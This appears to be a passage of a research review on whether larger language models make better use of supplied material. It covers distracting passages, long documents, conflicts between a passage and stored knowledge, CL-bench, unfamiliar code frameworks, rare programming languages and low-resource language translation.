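A hard distractor lowered the 3B model's score by 11 points, the 8B model's by 7 and the 70B model's by 6. Most of the improvement with size came between 3B and 8B.

These figures may understate the benefit of size, because a passage counted as hard for a model only if it misled that model. One passage mentioned the wrong film for Willie Nelson's song "On the Road Again", while explaining that this was a popular misconception. The probability of answering from this passage was 97% for the 3B model, 31% for the 8B and 4% for the 70B. If fewer passages are hard for larger models, a comparison restricted to hard passages misses that advantage.

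Better search doesn't remove the problem, because the irrelevant passages that a stronger search system ranks highly tend to look more like a real answer and are therefore more distracting. Training helps more. After Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned the 3B model on 800 questions, many paired with highly distracting passages, it beat the untuned 8B model on all four of their test sets, by 1 to 9 points.

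Even relevant material can lower a model's score. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to predict missing grammatical features of languages, a task that takes some inference as well as reading. Given a language's known features and evidence based on geography, the 8B model scored 0.66 out of 1 and the 70B model scored 0.79. Adding evidence from related languages raised the 70B model's score to 0.91 but lowered the 8B model's to 0.54. GPT-5.5 and the 31B version of Gemma 4 also did worse with all the evidence than with some of it, so a small parameter count can't be the only reason for the drop.

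### Finding a fact in a long document

Size makes much more difference when the model has to find the relevant sentence itself. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents. This guarantees that the documents contain the answers and that no model has seen them in training. Some questions needed a fact from one document, and others required the model to count, add or compare facts from several. A third kind asked about people or details that didn't appear in any document, so any specific answer had to be made up.

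Roig tested 35 open models, including three sizes of Llama 3.1. The first four rows below are for prompts of about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact in one document | 67% | 90% | 95% |
| Combining several documents | 34% | 73% | 86% |
| Making up an answer (lower is better) | 40% | 53% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 54% | 70% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy at 128,000 tokens | 44% | 42% | 58% |

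The 70B model found 23 percentage points more of the facts than the 8B model, and stored knowledge can't have helped. This is the clearest evidence that the 70B model reads better. The Qwen 2.5 models show the same trend, finding 83% of the facts at 14B, 88% at 32B and 94% at 72B.

But the 70B Llama also made up answers more often than the 8B when the documents didn't contain the answer. Someone who asks about a drug interaction that a guideline doesn't cover could be worse off with the larger model. Roig concludes that finding facts and avoiding made-up answers are separate abilities, and that the second depends more on a model's family than on its size. GLM 4.5 Air, from another developer, found facts about as well as the 70B Llama but made up answers only 3% to 6% of the time.

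The 70B model's advantage also disappears in very long prompts. At 128,000 tokens, its overall accuracy was slightly below the 8B's, partly because it made up answers to 57% of the unanswerable questions. A newer 4B model, a 2025 version of Qwen3, beat both Llamas at that length, with 60% accuracy. At 32,000 tokens, the Qwen3 model found 88% of single-document facts, close to the 70B Llama. Newer training methods can evidently make up for a large difference in parameter count.

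A poor result on a long document could mean that a model can't find the evidence or that it can't use it. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, separates these by asking the same questions with no evidence, with the whole text, with passages from a search, and with the evidence alone. The measure is

(score in the condition − score with no evidence) / (score with evidence alone − score with no evidence)

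Xia compares a model's performance with how well the same model does when someone has found the evidence for it, whereas Or compares it with perfect certainty. On Xia's measure, a value of 1 means the model does just as well when it has to find the evidence itself.

In Xia's main experiment with invented facts, three models of 12B to 14B parameters scored between 0.90 and 0.995 out of 1 when given the evidence alone, but 0.51 to 0.54 when given the whole text. Xia saw the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and a 24B Mistral model. In another experiment, Qwen2.5 14B recovered all of the advantage from texts of 4,000 tokens, 60% at 8,000, 30% at 16,000 and 16% at 32,000.

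Those last figures are suspiciously regular. From 8,000 tokens on, the share roughly halves each time the text doubles, and all three models end up at almost the same values. This would happen if the models had received only about the last 5,000 tokens of each text. At 32,000 tokens, the models also did best when the evidence was in the final tenth. Xia set the software to accept 32,768 tokens, so it shouldn't have cut anything off, but Roig found that the same Qwen model could extract 83% of single-document facts at a similar length. Some of Xia's questions were harder because they involved arithmetic or conflicting passages, but that probably doesn't explain such a large difference. The high scores with isolated evidence are therefore more trustworthy than the low scores in long texts.

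Two other studies suggest that the benefit of size levels off. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026), which also uses invented facts, Qwen2.5 72B cited exactly the right evidence every time, but a smaller model did so 95.6% of the time. *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?* (2025) had models mark the evidence for a claim in Czech and Slovak texts. A 4B and an 8B model produced invalid output more than half the time. Accuracy improved up to medium-sized models and then plateaued, and models of 14B to 32B offered the best balance of size and accuracy.

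The best current models still score slightly lower when they have to find the evidence themselves. *VELD-QA* (2026) tests nine models on questions about long documents with text and images. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did better with the whole document than with three pages from a search. But the best whole-document scores were 2.3 to 4.8 points below the scores with only the pages that contain the answer. Five of the other models did worse with the whole document than with the three pages.

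### When the text contradicts stored knowledge

The supplied text discussed so far was either correct or irrelevant. Supplied text can also contradict what the model has stored, either because the text is wrong or because the stored fact is out of date.

To test this, Or replaced the correct answer in each passage with a made-up name. The 1.5B model kept its original answer in 34.9% of cases, the 7B in 33.1% and the 72B in 42.5%. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, whose size is not public, did so in 47.1%. The study calls this prior dominance and suggests that safety training may contribute to it in GPT-4o mini, but doesn't test that.

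The evidence that larger models override the text more often is weak. The rate does not increase from 1.5B to 7B, and only one of the open models is larger. Because Or also used the 5% rule here, a model could count as overriding the text even while giving the made-up name a far higher probability. As Or acknowledges, the made-up names may also have been odd enough for a stronger model to detect.

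How often models follow false text depends heavily on the quality of that text. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies. In the 2021 study, models kept their stored answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage. In the 2024 study, models followed fluent passages written to support a false answer 96% of the time. Or's method is closer to that of the 2021 study. Strong models can be misled too. *Three Regimes* cites a test in which plausible false passages cut GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89% to 34% on questions it was meant to answer from memory.

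Sticking with a stored answer is good or bad depending on which source is right. Suppose that one of the two always is. If the text is right in a share c of conflicts, and the model keeps its stored answer in a share r of them, the share it gets right is

c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × r

Or's rates are about 34% for the smaller models and 42.5% for the 72B. At those rates, if a hospital supplies current guidelines and the text is right in 90% of conflicts, the smaller models would get 63% of the conflicts right and the 72B would get 56%. If the text comes from unreliable web pages and is right in only 10%, the 72B would do better, with 44% against 37%. They would do equally well if the text were right half the time.

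This calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to reject a passage whether it is true or false. Ideally, it would reject false claims and accept true updates. Or's test contains only false passages, so it can't show whether the 72B model is better at distinguishing true passages from false ones. For someone using new medical guidelines, that ability matters more than how often the model rejects passages overall.

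### Resisting false claims and copying stray words

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favour words simply because they have appeared in its context. They measured it as a change in a token's raw score, which the model later converts into a probability:

pull = score with the context − score without it

The model might, for example, have to complete "The capital of Germany is". The researchers placed one of four kinds of text before this prompt: a false claim (that the capital is Munich), a related fact (that the capital of France is Paris), an unrelated fact (that dolphins are mammals) or a random word ("Telescope"). They then measured how much the added text shifted the model towards the wrong word it had introduced.

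In the Cerebras-GPT family, the pull of a false claim fell from 9.69 in the smallest model, with 111 million parameters, to 2.30 in the model with 13 billion. The pull of a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. These figures are the basis for the claim that larger models are four times more resistant to misinformation but twice as prone to copying arbitrary words. The changes were smaller in Pythia, another family, where the pull of false claims fell by a little over half and the pull of random words rose by about two-thirds.

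Both trends follow power laws, with the pull proportional to a power of the number of parameters. In Cerebras-GPT, the exponent is −0.33 for false claims and +0.22 for random words. If the trends continued beyond 13B, going from 8B to 70B would halve the pull of a false claim and increase that of a random word by 60%. Nobody has checked this at 70B. Both families are also older models that were not fine-tuned as assistants, so they had not been trained to follow a supplied document.

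The 13B model's resistance to false claims would often change its answer to a question like this, while its greater tendency to copy random words hardly ever would. After a false claim, it was the only model in the Cerebras-GPT family that still scored the true answer above the false one, though by only about 1 point, or odds of roughly 3 to 1. After a random word, the true answer led by about 8 points in the same model, or odds of several thousand to 1.

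The researchers suggest that larger models get better both at repeating patterns in the context and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they have stored. A random word isn't a claim, so there is nothing to filter. But the same filter could remove a true update. If Germany's capital had moved to Munich after training, a model that filtered out the sentence about Munich would be wrong. The experiment doesn't test this case.

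### How much weight should a model give its own answer?

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, compare models with an ideal reasoner, who would multiply the odds of each answer before seeing the evidence by the strength of the evidence. In their formula, a model first raises its original odds to a power w:

final odds = (original odds)^w × strength of the evidence

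For the ideal reasoner, w is 1. Suppose a model assigns its own answer four times the probability of an alternative that a tool then proposes. The tool's evidence has to overcome odds of 4 to 1 if w is 1, but only about 1.7 to 1 if w is 0.4.

On arithmetic questions, the weight w was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models with a reported value. By this standard, the models relied too little on their own answers. Parameter count did not determine w, which varied between models of the same size and between subjects.

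Being able to spot an error does little to stop a model from adopting it. On logic puzzles, models that correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when it was presented as evidence. *Task Matters* (2025) found that, on tasks that require knowledge, conflicts between text and memory hurt every model tested.

Kawada and Kellis also show that the same evidence can help a weak model and harm a strong one. For example, suppose a model always follows a source that is right 80% of the time. If the model would have scored 40% alone, its score rises to 80%, but if it would have scored 95%, its score drops to 80%. A larger model can therefore gain less from supplied knowledge, or lose accuracy, without being any worse at reading it.

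### Training affects how much a model relies on the text

Developers increasingly train models on long texts so that the models can handle long prompts. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, argue that this training can reduce how much knowledge a model stores. If the information needed to predict the next word is already in the context, the model can copy it instead of learning it.

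Researchers trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of books, changing only how much text a model could process at once, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. At all four sizes, accuracy on questions without reference material peaked at a context length of around 2,000 tokens and then declined. When the researchers kept the sequences long but removed the useful connections between distant parts of the text, both the improvement and the decline disappeared.

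They also fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 14B on exam questions in health, law, economics and psychology. Every training question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the right field. Models trained with more documents from the right field did better when the test included helpful documents, but worse when it included none, and worse again when the documents supported a wrong answer. This also held across model sizes.

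Two models with the same parameter count can use a supplied passage quite differently because their developers trained them differently. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on questions paired with the right guideline can expect it to read guidelines better, but also to do worse when the search returns an outdated guideline or nothing useful.

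## Do larger models apply supplied specialist material better?

A model can find a stated answer with one successful lookup, but following a manual or a legal code takes many. The model has to find every rule that affects the job, including rules the user never mentioned, and follow them all while it writes. In the guideline test with the trapped nerve, the prompt contained the right rule, but Gemini 3.8 Flash usually applied a different one from the same entry.

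Suppose a job has 17 requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability p. The chance of meeting them all is p¹⁷, which is 17% if p is 0.90 and 42% if p is 0.95. A larger model that is only slightly more reliable on each requirement could therefore complete far more jobs. But raising p from 0.70 to 0.75 only raises the chance from 0.2% to 0.8%, so a real improvement among weak models might barely change the share of jobs completed.

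### CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench, a test of this kind. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing knowledge that a model was unlikely to have stored, because the experts had invented it, altered real material, or chosen something obscure or very recent. One context sets out the legal system of a fictional country, and the model has to decide cases under it. Others contain product manuals, the rules of new games or tables of experimental data. The prompts average about 10,400 tokens.

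The contexts come with 1,899 tasks. Each task has a list of yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 on average, and GPT-5.1 checks every answer against the list. A task counts as solved only if the answer meets all the criteria.

Ten leading models from 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last with 13.2%. When the researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 of the tasks, GPT-5.1 solved 0.9%, so nearly all of its score came from the supplied knowledge. There is no human score for comparison.

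In one task, the context was the manual for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and told the model to use a nonexistent command to skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but the alternative it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance and didn't specify the drone or its destination. The answer met two of the four criteria.

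Dou and colleagues also sorted the failures by type of error, and many answers had more than one. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misused something, and 35% broke a formatting instruction. For Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models, the figures were 66%, 63% and 46%. The researchers conclude that stronger models overlook less of the context but still struggle to apply it. This pattern is partly a result of counting only failures. As a share of all tasks, ignored material drops from about 57% for Doubao to 42% for GPT-5.1. Misused material also drops, but by less, from 55% to 47%.

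Performance depends heavily on the type of task, even within one field. Every model solved more than 29% of tasks that involve finding and applying explicit legal provisions. They did much worse at legal advice, which requires judging evidence and deciding which principles apply. Qwen 3 Max scored over 25 points lower on legal advice.

Scores also fell as contexts got longer. Most models solved 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% of those with more than 32,000. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its overall score from 21.2% to 23.7%, with no change in parameters.

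These results don't isolate the effect of size. The ten models differ in training too, and they come from eight companies, several of which don't publish parameter counts. Newer models aren't always better, since GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, well below GPT-5.1. Developers have since replaced all ten, but published scores for their successors are scarce. LLM Stats' *CL-bench*, a page that collects results, lists only MiniMax M3, at 20.5%, which would have placed third among the original ten.

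### What the models overlook

GPT-5.1 usually comes much closer to a correct answer than its CL-bench score suggests. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that it met 76% of the criteria but solved 22.6% of the tasks. If its failures were independent, it would have solved only about 1% of tasks with 17 criteria, so the failures must be concentrated in certain tasks.

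Scoring whole tasks also makes models look further apart. The open model Qwen3.5 27B met 69% of the criteria, about nine-tenths as many as GPT-5.1, and solved 14.1% of the tasks, fewer than two-thirds as many. But the strict scoring probably doesn't change which models rank higher. *CL-bench Life* (2026), a follow-up that uses everyday material such as bank statements, found that the ranking of ten models stayed broadly the same when answers could pass by meeting only some of the criteria.

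Zhong and colleagues divided the criteria into those about the content of an answer and those about local rules it must follow. For example, a user might ask a model to find anomalies in a log of events, where the context requires a particular warning label for any skipped event number. Noticing the gap is content, and adding the label is a local rule. At least 55% of all criteria test local rules and at least 23% test content. The two classifiers disagreed on the rest. When GPT-5.1 failed a task by a single criterion, that criterion tested a local rule three times out of four.

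Most of these rules appear somewhere in the context, but a reader couldn't guess 77% of them from the user's question. This may explain why retrieval methods, which look for passages related to the question, help so little here. Zhong and colleagues tried twelve methods with GPT-5.1, some of which selected or reorganised parts of the context while others had the model criticise its own draft. None beat a plain prompt by more than one point. However, all twelve scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, which suggests that the researchers tested the methods on only a sample of the tasks. The margin of error would then be around five points either way.

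Another method did help. The model first lists the rules it finds in the context, then uses the list to write an answer, checks the answer against the list and repairs any violations. This raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1% on the full test. The extra computation can't explain the gain, because the same amount of general self-criticism added nothing, and giving the model the rules from a different task lowered its score. When asked to list the rules, GPT-5.1 found 94% of the rules covered by the test's criteria, so it could identify them but didn't do so unless told to.

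### CL-bench at different sizes

The best comparison within a model family is in *ContextGuard* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested Qwen3.5 at 4B and 9B, with both models reasoning before they answered. The 4B model solved 9.6% of the tasks and the 9B model solved 10.4%. That difference of 15 tasks out of 1,899 could be due to chance, and the larger model did slightly worse on tasks that require finding patterns in data.

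The two models may still differ in how well they follow material. Both may be in the range where following it more closely rarely turns a failure into a success. Nearly half of the 4B model's failed answers missed three criteria or fewer, and Jin and colleagues don't report how many criteria the 9B model met.

The researchers also tested a method in which the model drafts an answer, sorts the draft into parts that are right and parts that may be wrong or incomplete, and revises only the doubtful parts. Leaving the rest alone matters because ordinary self-correction often breaks something that was already right. The method brought the 4B model to 13.9%, well above the plain 9B model, and the 9B model to 15.8%. However, the researchers wrote different checks for each of CL-bench's four categories, so some of the gain may not carry over to other material.

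Training can help a small model about as much. *Context-CoT* (2026), by several of the same researchers, raised the 4B model's score from 9.1% to 12.9% by training it on worked examples of reasoning from a context. Training on the answers alone barely helped. *From Context to Skills* (2026) extracted a set of skills from each context for the model to use, without changing its parameters. These skills raised the older GPT-4.1's score from 11.1% to 16.5%, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's score without them.

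| Model | Plain | With method | Gain (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 9.1% | 12.9% | 3.8 | *Context-CoT* |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 9.6% | 13.9% | 4.2 | Jin and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.4% | 15.8% | 5.4 | Jin and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 14.1% | 19.4% | 5.3 | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 16.5% | 5.4 | *From Context to Skills* |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1% | 22.3% | 6.2 | Zhong and colleagues |
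| GPT-5.1 | 22.6% | 28.1% | 5.6 | Zhong and colleagues |

Going from 4B to 27B parameters adds about 4.5 points, roughly what a good method adds at either size. This is only a rough comparison, because Jin and colleagues used their own judge model and scored each criterion separately. Still, the gains from a method are similar across the table and don't shrink for the stronger models, so on this test the gains from a better model and a better method seem to be additive.

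### Unfamiliar software

In *KOCO-BENCH*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can learn to use unfamiliar software frameworks, collections of ready-made code that programmers build on. They gathered the documentation, source code and usage examples of 11 recent frameworks. They wrote 107 multiple-choice questions about some of the frameworks. For others, they took 131 functions from real projects and had models write each one from a description. A function counted as correct if it passed all its tests, which averaged 8.6 per function.

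The study includes Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder at 7B and 32B. Both models' training data ends in February 2024, and the researchers mostly chose frameworks that appeared later. They tried several ways of adding the reference material, but only on the 7B model.

| Qwen2.5-Coder | Questions right | Functions right (average) | Functions right (approximate count) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B alone | 19.6% | 7.5% | 8 of 131 |
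| 7B with retrieval | 30.3% | 7.4% | 10 |
| 7B with continued pretraining | 29.7% | 6.5% | 8 |
| 32B alone | 37.5% | 5.2% | 7 |

The apparent drop in coding from 7B to 32B is a difference of about one function. Jiang and colleagues average the scores for four areas of software, giving each area equal weight, although the areas contain roughly 53, 52, 18 and 8 functions. (These numbers, and the counts in the table, are inferred from the published percentages.) The 32B model solved one more function than the 7B in the largest area and two fewer in the area with 18. Jiang and colleagues noticed that larger models in that area tended to call outside code that didn't exist or wouldn't run in the test environment. The two models passed nearly the same share of individual tests, at 15.5% and 14.8%. The coding test therefore shows no clear effect of size.

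The improvement on the questions is much larger, but neither model had reference material when answering them, so it can't show that the 32B model applies such material better. The 32B model can't have stored much about frameworks that came out after its training either, so it was probably better at ruling out options by analogy with older software. The selection of questions also exaggerates the gap, because Jiang and colleagues discarded every question that three small models, including the 7B, all answered correctly. This removed only questions that the 7B had got right, while the 32B may have got some of them wrong.

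Retrieval closed 60% of the gap between the 7B model's score on the questions and the 32B model's. The study didn't test the 32B model with retrieval, so it can't show which size gains more from retrieval.

Retrieval helped much less with coding, which fits the difference between finding an answer and applying a set of rules. One good passage can be enough to answer a multiple-choice question, but a function has to make every call correctly and handle all data in the form the framework expects. About a third of the 7B model's errors came from calling functions that don't exist or giving real ones the wrong inputs. In one case, the model generated a series of plausible names for calculations that the framework doesn't offer. In another, it combined two scores even though the framework calculates one for each token and the other for a whole answer.

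Two refinements worked slightly better. Searching by meaning instead of by matching words gave an average of 8.8% (about 11 functions). Fine-tuning on pairs of a description and the matching code raised the average from 7.5% to 8.9%, and the number of functions from about 8 to about 13. The average rose proportionally less because most of the extra functions were in one large area, which counts for only a quarter of the average.

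Training on the raw material also worked less well for frameworks with more material, while retrieval showed no such trend. When the researchers trained a model on one framework and then on another from a different field, its score on the first fell from 7.1% to 3.6%. The score did not fall when the second framework came from the same field.

### Programming languages with almost no training text

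Learning a whole programming language is a harder version of the same problem, because a single grammatical mistake stops the program from running. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) used two new languages, Gleam and MoonBit. GitHub, the main public store of code, held about 2,900 projects in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit, compared with 21.5 million in Python.

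Two OpenAI models and two 32B Qwen models attempted the same 227 difficult problems in several programming languages. They solved 70–89% in Python and 27–84% in less common languages such as Lua and Haskell, but only 0–1% in Gleam and MoonBit. On easier problems in Gleam and MoonBit, they solved up to 20%, partly because a one-line calculation can look the same in many languages. Most failures in these two languages were syntax errors, compared with fewer than 10% of failures in most of the established languages.

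The researchers then added to the prompt either the five most similar pieces of code from a collection or summaries of relevant documentation. On the hard problems in Gleam, neither got any model much above 2%. Results were better in MoonBit, where OpenAI's o3-mini reached about 12% with code examples. Examples generally helped more than documentation and removed more of the syntax errors. These tests didn't include a smaller model, so they can't show whether a 32B model is better than an 8B model at learning a language from a prompt.

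Training helped far more. The researchers fine-tuned the 32B models on functions paired with descriptions. They also tried continued pretraining on all the code and documentation they could find, which came to 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. Those amounts are tiny for pretraining but many times larger than the fine-tuning data.

Continued pretraining can damage an assistant model's ability to follow instructions, so they applied it to the base model, the version before any assistant training. They then restored the assistant behaviour by arithmetic on the parameters:

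final model = further-trained base + (assistant − original base)

The part in brackets is everything that assistant training changed. Adding it costs almost nothing, because it involves no new training.

| Hard problems solved | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, no help | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, fine-tuned | 3.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 3.9% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, continued pretraining | 4.4% | 19.9% |
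| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, continued pretraining | 12.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, with assistant behaviour added | 22.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, with assistant behaviour added | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The 8B Qwen3 model with the full treatment beat the fine-tuned 32B Qwen3 model in both languages. Giagnorio and colleagues present this as evidence that a good method can improve results more than a fourfold increase in size. But the 32B model never had the full treatment, because Alibaba didn't release a base version of it.

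With the same treatment, the 32B model led the 8B model by 4 points in Gleam and 13 in MoonBit. The two models come from different generations, and the 32B had specialised in code, so the gap isn't purely an effect of size. The table shows that both models started with scores near zero, and that the choice of training changed those scores by much more than the gap between the models. A company with an in-house programming language and a single graphics card could get most of the benefit from an 8B model.

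### Letting the model search and test

In the experiments so far, the model mostly had to work from material the researchers supplied. Jiang and colleagues also tested agents, which are programs that let a model search through files, run code and revise its work over many steps. The agents could consult all the material on a framework and the project with the target function removed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 6.1% to 34.2%, the highest coding score in the study, when it ran in Anthropic's agent program Claude Code. It used about 620,000 tokens per function, compared with 1,760 for the model alone. The score gives each area equal weight, so nearly half of the 34.2 points come from five functions in an area that has only eight. Counting all functions equally gives a smaller gain, from about 9 to 36 out of 131, or from 7% to 27%.

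Two open-source agent programs, SWE-agent and OpenHands, did not improve Qwen2.5-Coder 32B's results. Its average fell from 5.2% to 4.5% with one and 3.6% with the other. The model often lost track of the original task or repeated the same searches. To find out whether the programs or the model caused the poor results, the researchers also ran both programs with Sonnet 4.5.

| Functions right (average, approximate count) | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
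|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5.2% (7) | 6.1% (9) |
| SWE-agent | 4.5% (5) | 18.5% (24) |
| OpenHands | 3.6% (3) | 17.5% (20) |
| Claude Code | not tested | 34.2% (36) |

Without the material, the two models performed almost equally. With the material and the same agent program, Sonnet, the stronger model, solved roughly five times as many functions as the other or more. The agent program also made a large difference. With the same model, Claude Code solved about 50% more functions than SWE-agent.

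Besides using the reference material, the agents could read the surrounding project and run their code to see what failed. Jiang and colleagues didn't test an agent without the framework's documentation and source code, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from learning the framework and how much from trial and error.

In this experiment, nearly all of the improvement came from combining the stronger model with the agent program, but on CL-bench the methods helped weak and strong models by similar amounts. A likely reason is that the CL-bench methods guide the model through a few fixed steps, while an agent has to choose what to read next.

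The difference between the two columns can't be attributed to parameter count. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Sonnet 4.5, which is a year newer than Qwen2.5-Coder, and the Qwen model wasn't specifically trained to work as an agent. When researchers compared sizes within one family, the larger model had a small advantage on CL-bench and none in the coding test. Methods and training produced larger gains than size did, but neither comparison included a model with 70B parameters or more.

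## Do larger models close the gap in low-resource languages?

Languages with almost no text online allow some of the most direct comparisons of model sizes, because no model can have learned much of them in training and researchers can give every model the same material. Linguists have written a grammar book or a dictionary for more than half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. In a typical experiment, the model translates a sentence using a prompt that contains dictionary entries for the sentence's words, a few similar sentences with their translations (parallel examples) and parts of a grammar.

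Researchers usually score the translations automatically, from 0 to 100. BLEU measures how many words and short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. chrF does the same with short sequences of characters, so it gives some credit for a word with the wrong ending. A variant, chrF++, also counts whole words and pairs of words.

### Manchu

Manchu was an official language of China's Qing dynasty and now has very few native speakers. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2025) had several models translate 337 Manchu sentences into English. A program split each word into its stem and endings, looked up the pieces in a dictionary, and found the ten most similar sentences among 3,520 translated ones.

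The dictionary helped most. GPT-4o scored 3.44 BLEU without any material and 7.55 with dictionary entries. Given only the entries for the stems in one three-word sentence, GPT-4o wrote that the ruler of the banner comes. Adding entries for the endings corrected "comes" to "came", and adding an entry for the whole phrase corrected "ruler" to "lieutenant-general".

Ten similar parallel examples raised the score further, to 8.84, while ten random ones added almost nothing. Excerpts from a grammar book made little difference, with scores from 8.26 to 8.90 depending on the version. Asking the model to analyse the grammar step by step lowered the score, because it carried mistakes from its analysis into the translation.

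Pei and colleagues then gave models of different sizes the dictionary entries and the similar examples, but no grammar. They added a third score, which compares the meaning of two sentences.

| Model | BLEU | chrF | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 0.27 | 10.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1.81 | 22.0 | 38.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.05 | 26.6 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.31 | 31.0 | 56.8 |
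| GPT-4o | 8.84 | 33.7 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.35 | 37.9 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o without material | 3.44 | 21.9 | 34.2 |

BLEU doubles from 8B to 70B, but the other two scores rise by only about a sixth. BLEU is unreliable when scores are this low. One model wrote "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant" where the human translation was "From there onwards beasts were plentiful", and received a BLEU score of 5. BLEU also ranks GPT-4o without the material above the 8B model with it, while the other two scores put the 8B model clearly ahead.

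Only GPT-4o has a published score without the supplied material, so we don't know how much the material helped either Llama model. The table alone can't show that the 70B model used the dictionary better, because it may have already known more Manchu.

To test for this, the researchers disguised the language by replacing each vowel with the next vowel in the alphabet and each consonant with the next consonant, so that *amban* became *encep*. They changed the sentences, the dictionary and the examples this way but left the English as it was. No model can have stored anything about this invented language, so the models had to rely on the prompt. Scores fell slightly for most models and more noticeably for DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese training data may have included more Manchu. Among the Llama models, scores still rose with size.

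This means that knowledge of Manchu from training probably doesn't explain most of the difference between the 8B and 70B models. But larger models are also better at following instructions and at writing plausible English from a few clues. The 1B model often produced no usable translation. Testing the models on the disguised sentences without a dictionary would have shown how much each could score by guessing.

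### Word-by-word glosses

Ramos, Chimoto and colleagues (2024), in *GRAMMAMT*, come closer to a proper baseline. They tested Llama 3 8B and 70B on the endangered languages Gitksan, Lezgi, Natugu and Tsez. Both models always received 21 example translations, and in one version of the test they also received a gloss of the sentence, which gives the English meaning and the grammatical role of each part of each word. For example, the gloss of the Swahili sentence meaning "S/he saw him/her" marks a third-person subject, the past tense and the verb "see".

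| Average over four languages | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, examples only | 2.38 | 3.94 |
| BLEU, with gloss | 8.36 | 15.97 |
| chrF++, examples only | 20.8 | 21.9 |
| chrF++, with gloss | 35.0 | 41.5 |
| Gain in chrF++ | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| Share of the chrF++ gap closed | 18% | 25% |

With examples only, the two models had nearly the same chrF++ score, so it makes little difference whether their gains are measured in points or as a share of the remaining gap. The 70B model gained more from the gloss by both measures. It also did better than the smaller model with the gloss in all four languages, including Tsez, which had by far the most test sentences (445). This is good evidence that a 70B model can get more out of the same specialist material.

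It is less clear that the larger model is better at learning a language. A gloss already provides labelled English words, so Llama mostly had to turn them into an English sentence. The specialist knowledge came from a separate model, GlossLM, which produced the glosses and had trained on glossed sentences in these four languages.

When the Llama models had to write the gloss themselves before translating, the 70B model's advantage almost disappeared, with a score of 4.25 BLEU against 3.95 for the 8B model. The 70B model got fewer than 21% of the words right in its own Tsez glosses, while GlossLM, a specialised model, got up to 88% right. The larger general model couldn't make up for the missing knowledge, but it used that knowledge better than the smaller one did when a specialised model supplied it.

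Gains seem to level off above 70 billion parameters. With the same glosses, Mixtral 8x22B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 140 billion parameters in total, scored 17.0 BLEU, and GPT-4o scored 18.7.

Ramos and colleagues also tested five languages that are more common online: Swahili, Yoruba, Icelandic, Marathi and Kannada. With 21 examples and no glosses, average BLEU rose from 10.1 for the 8B model to 16.7 for the 70B, a gain of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 in the endangered languages. The larger model had probably learned more of these languages in training, but it may also have learned more from the examples, which came from the same collection as the test sentences.

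### One grammar book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has almost no presence on the web, but it has a detailed grammar book. Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues used the book to build a test called Machine Translation from One Book. They reported that a language model could learn to translate Kalamang from the book in its prompt. If so, a model with a long enough context could learn a rare language by reading about it, much as a linguist does.

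However, the test includes a bilingual word list and a set of parallel sentences as well as the grammar. *Cartridges* (2025) notes that these don't fit into the context of Llama 3 models together with the longer of two extracts from the book, so the full material can't be used to compare the 8B and 70B versions. *MiniMax-01* (2025) uses the test to measure how well a model learns from long prompts. Every prompt with half or all of the book also contained 375 example translations, so a high score can't show that the model learned from the explanations of grammar.

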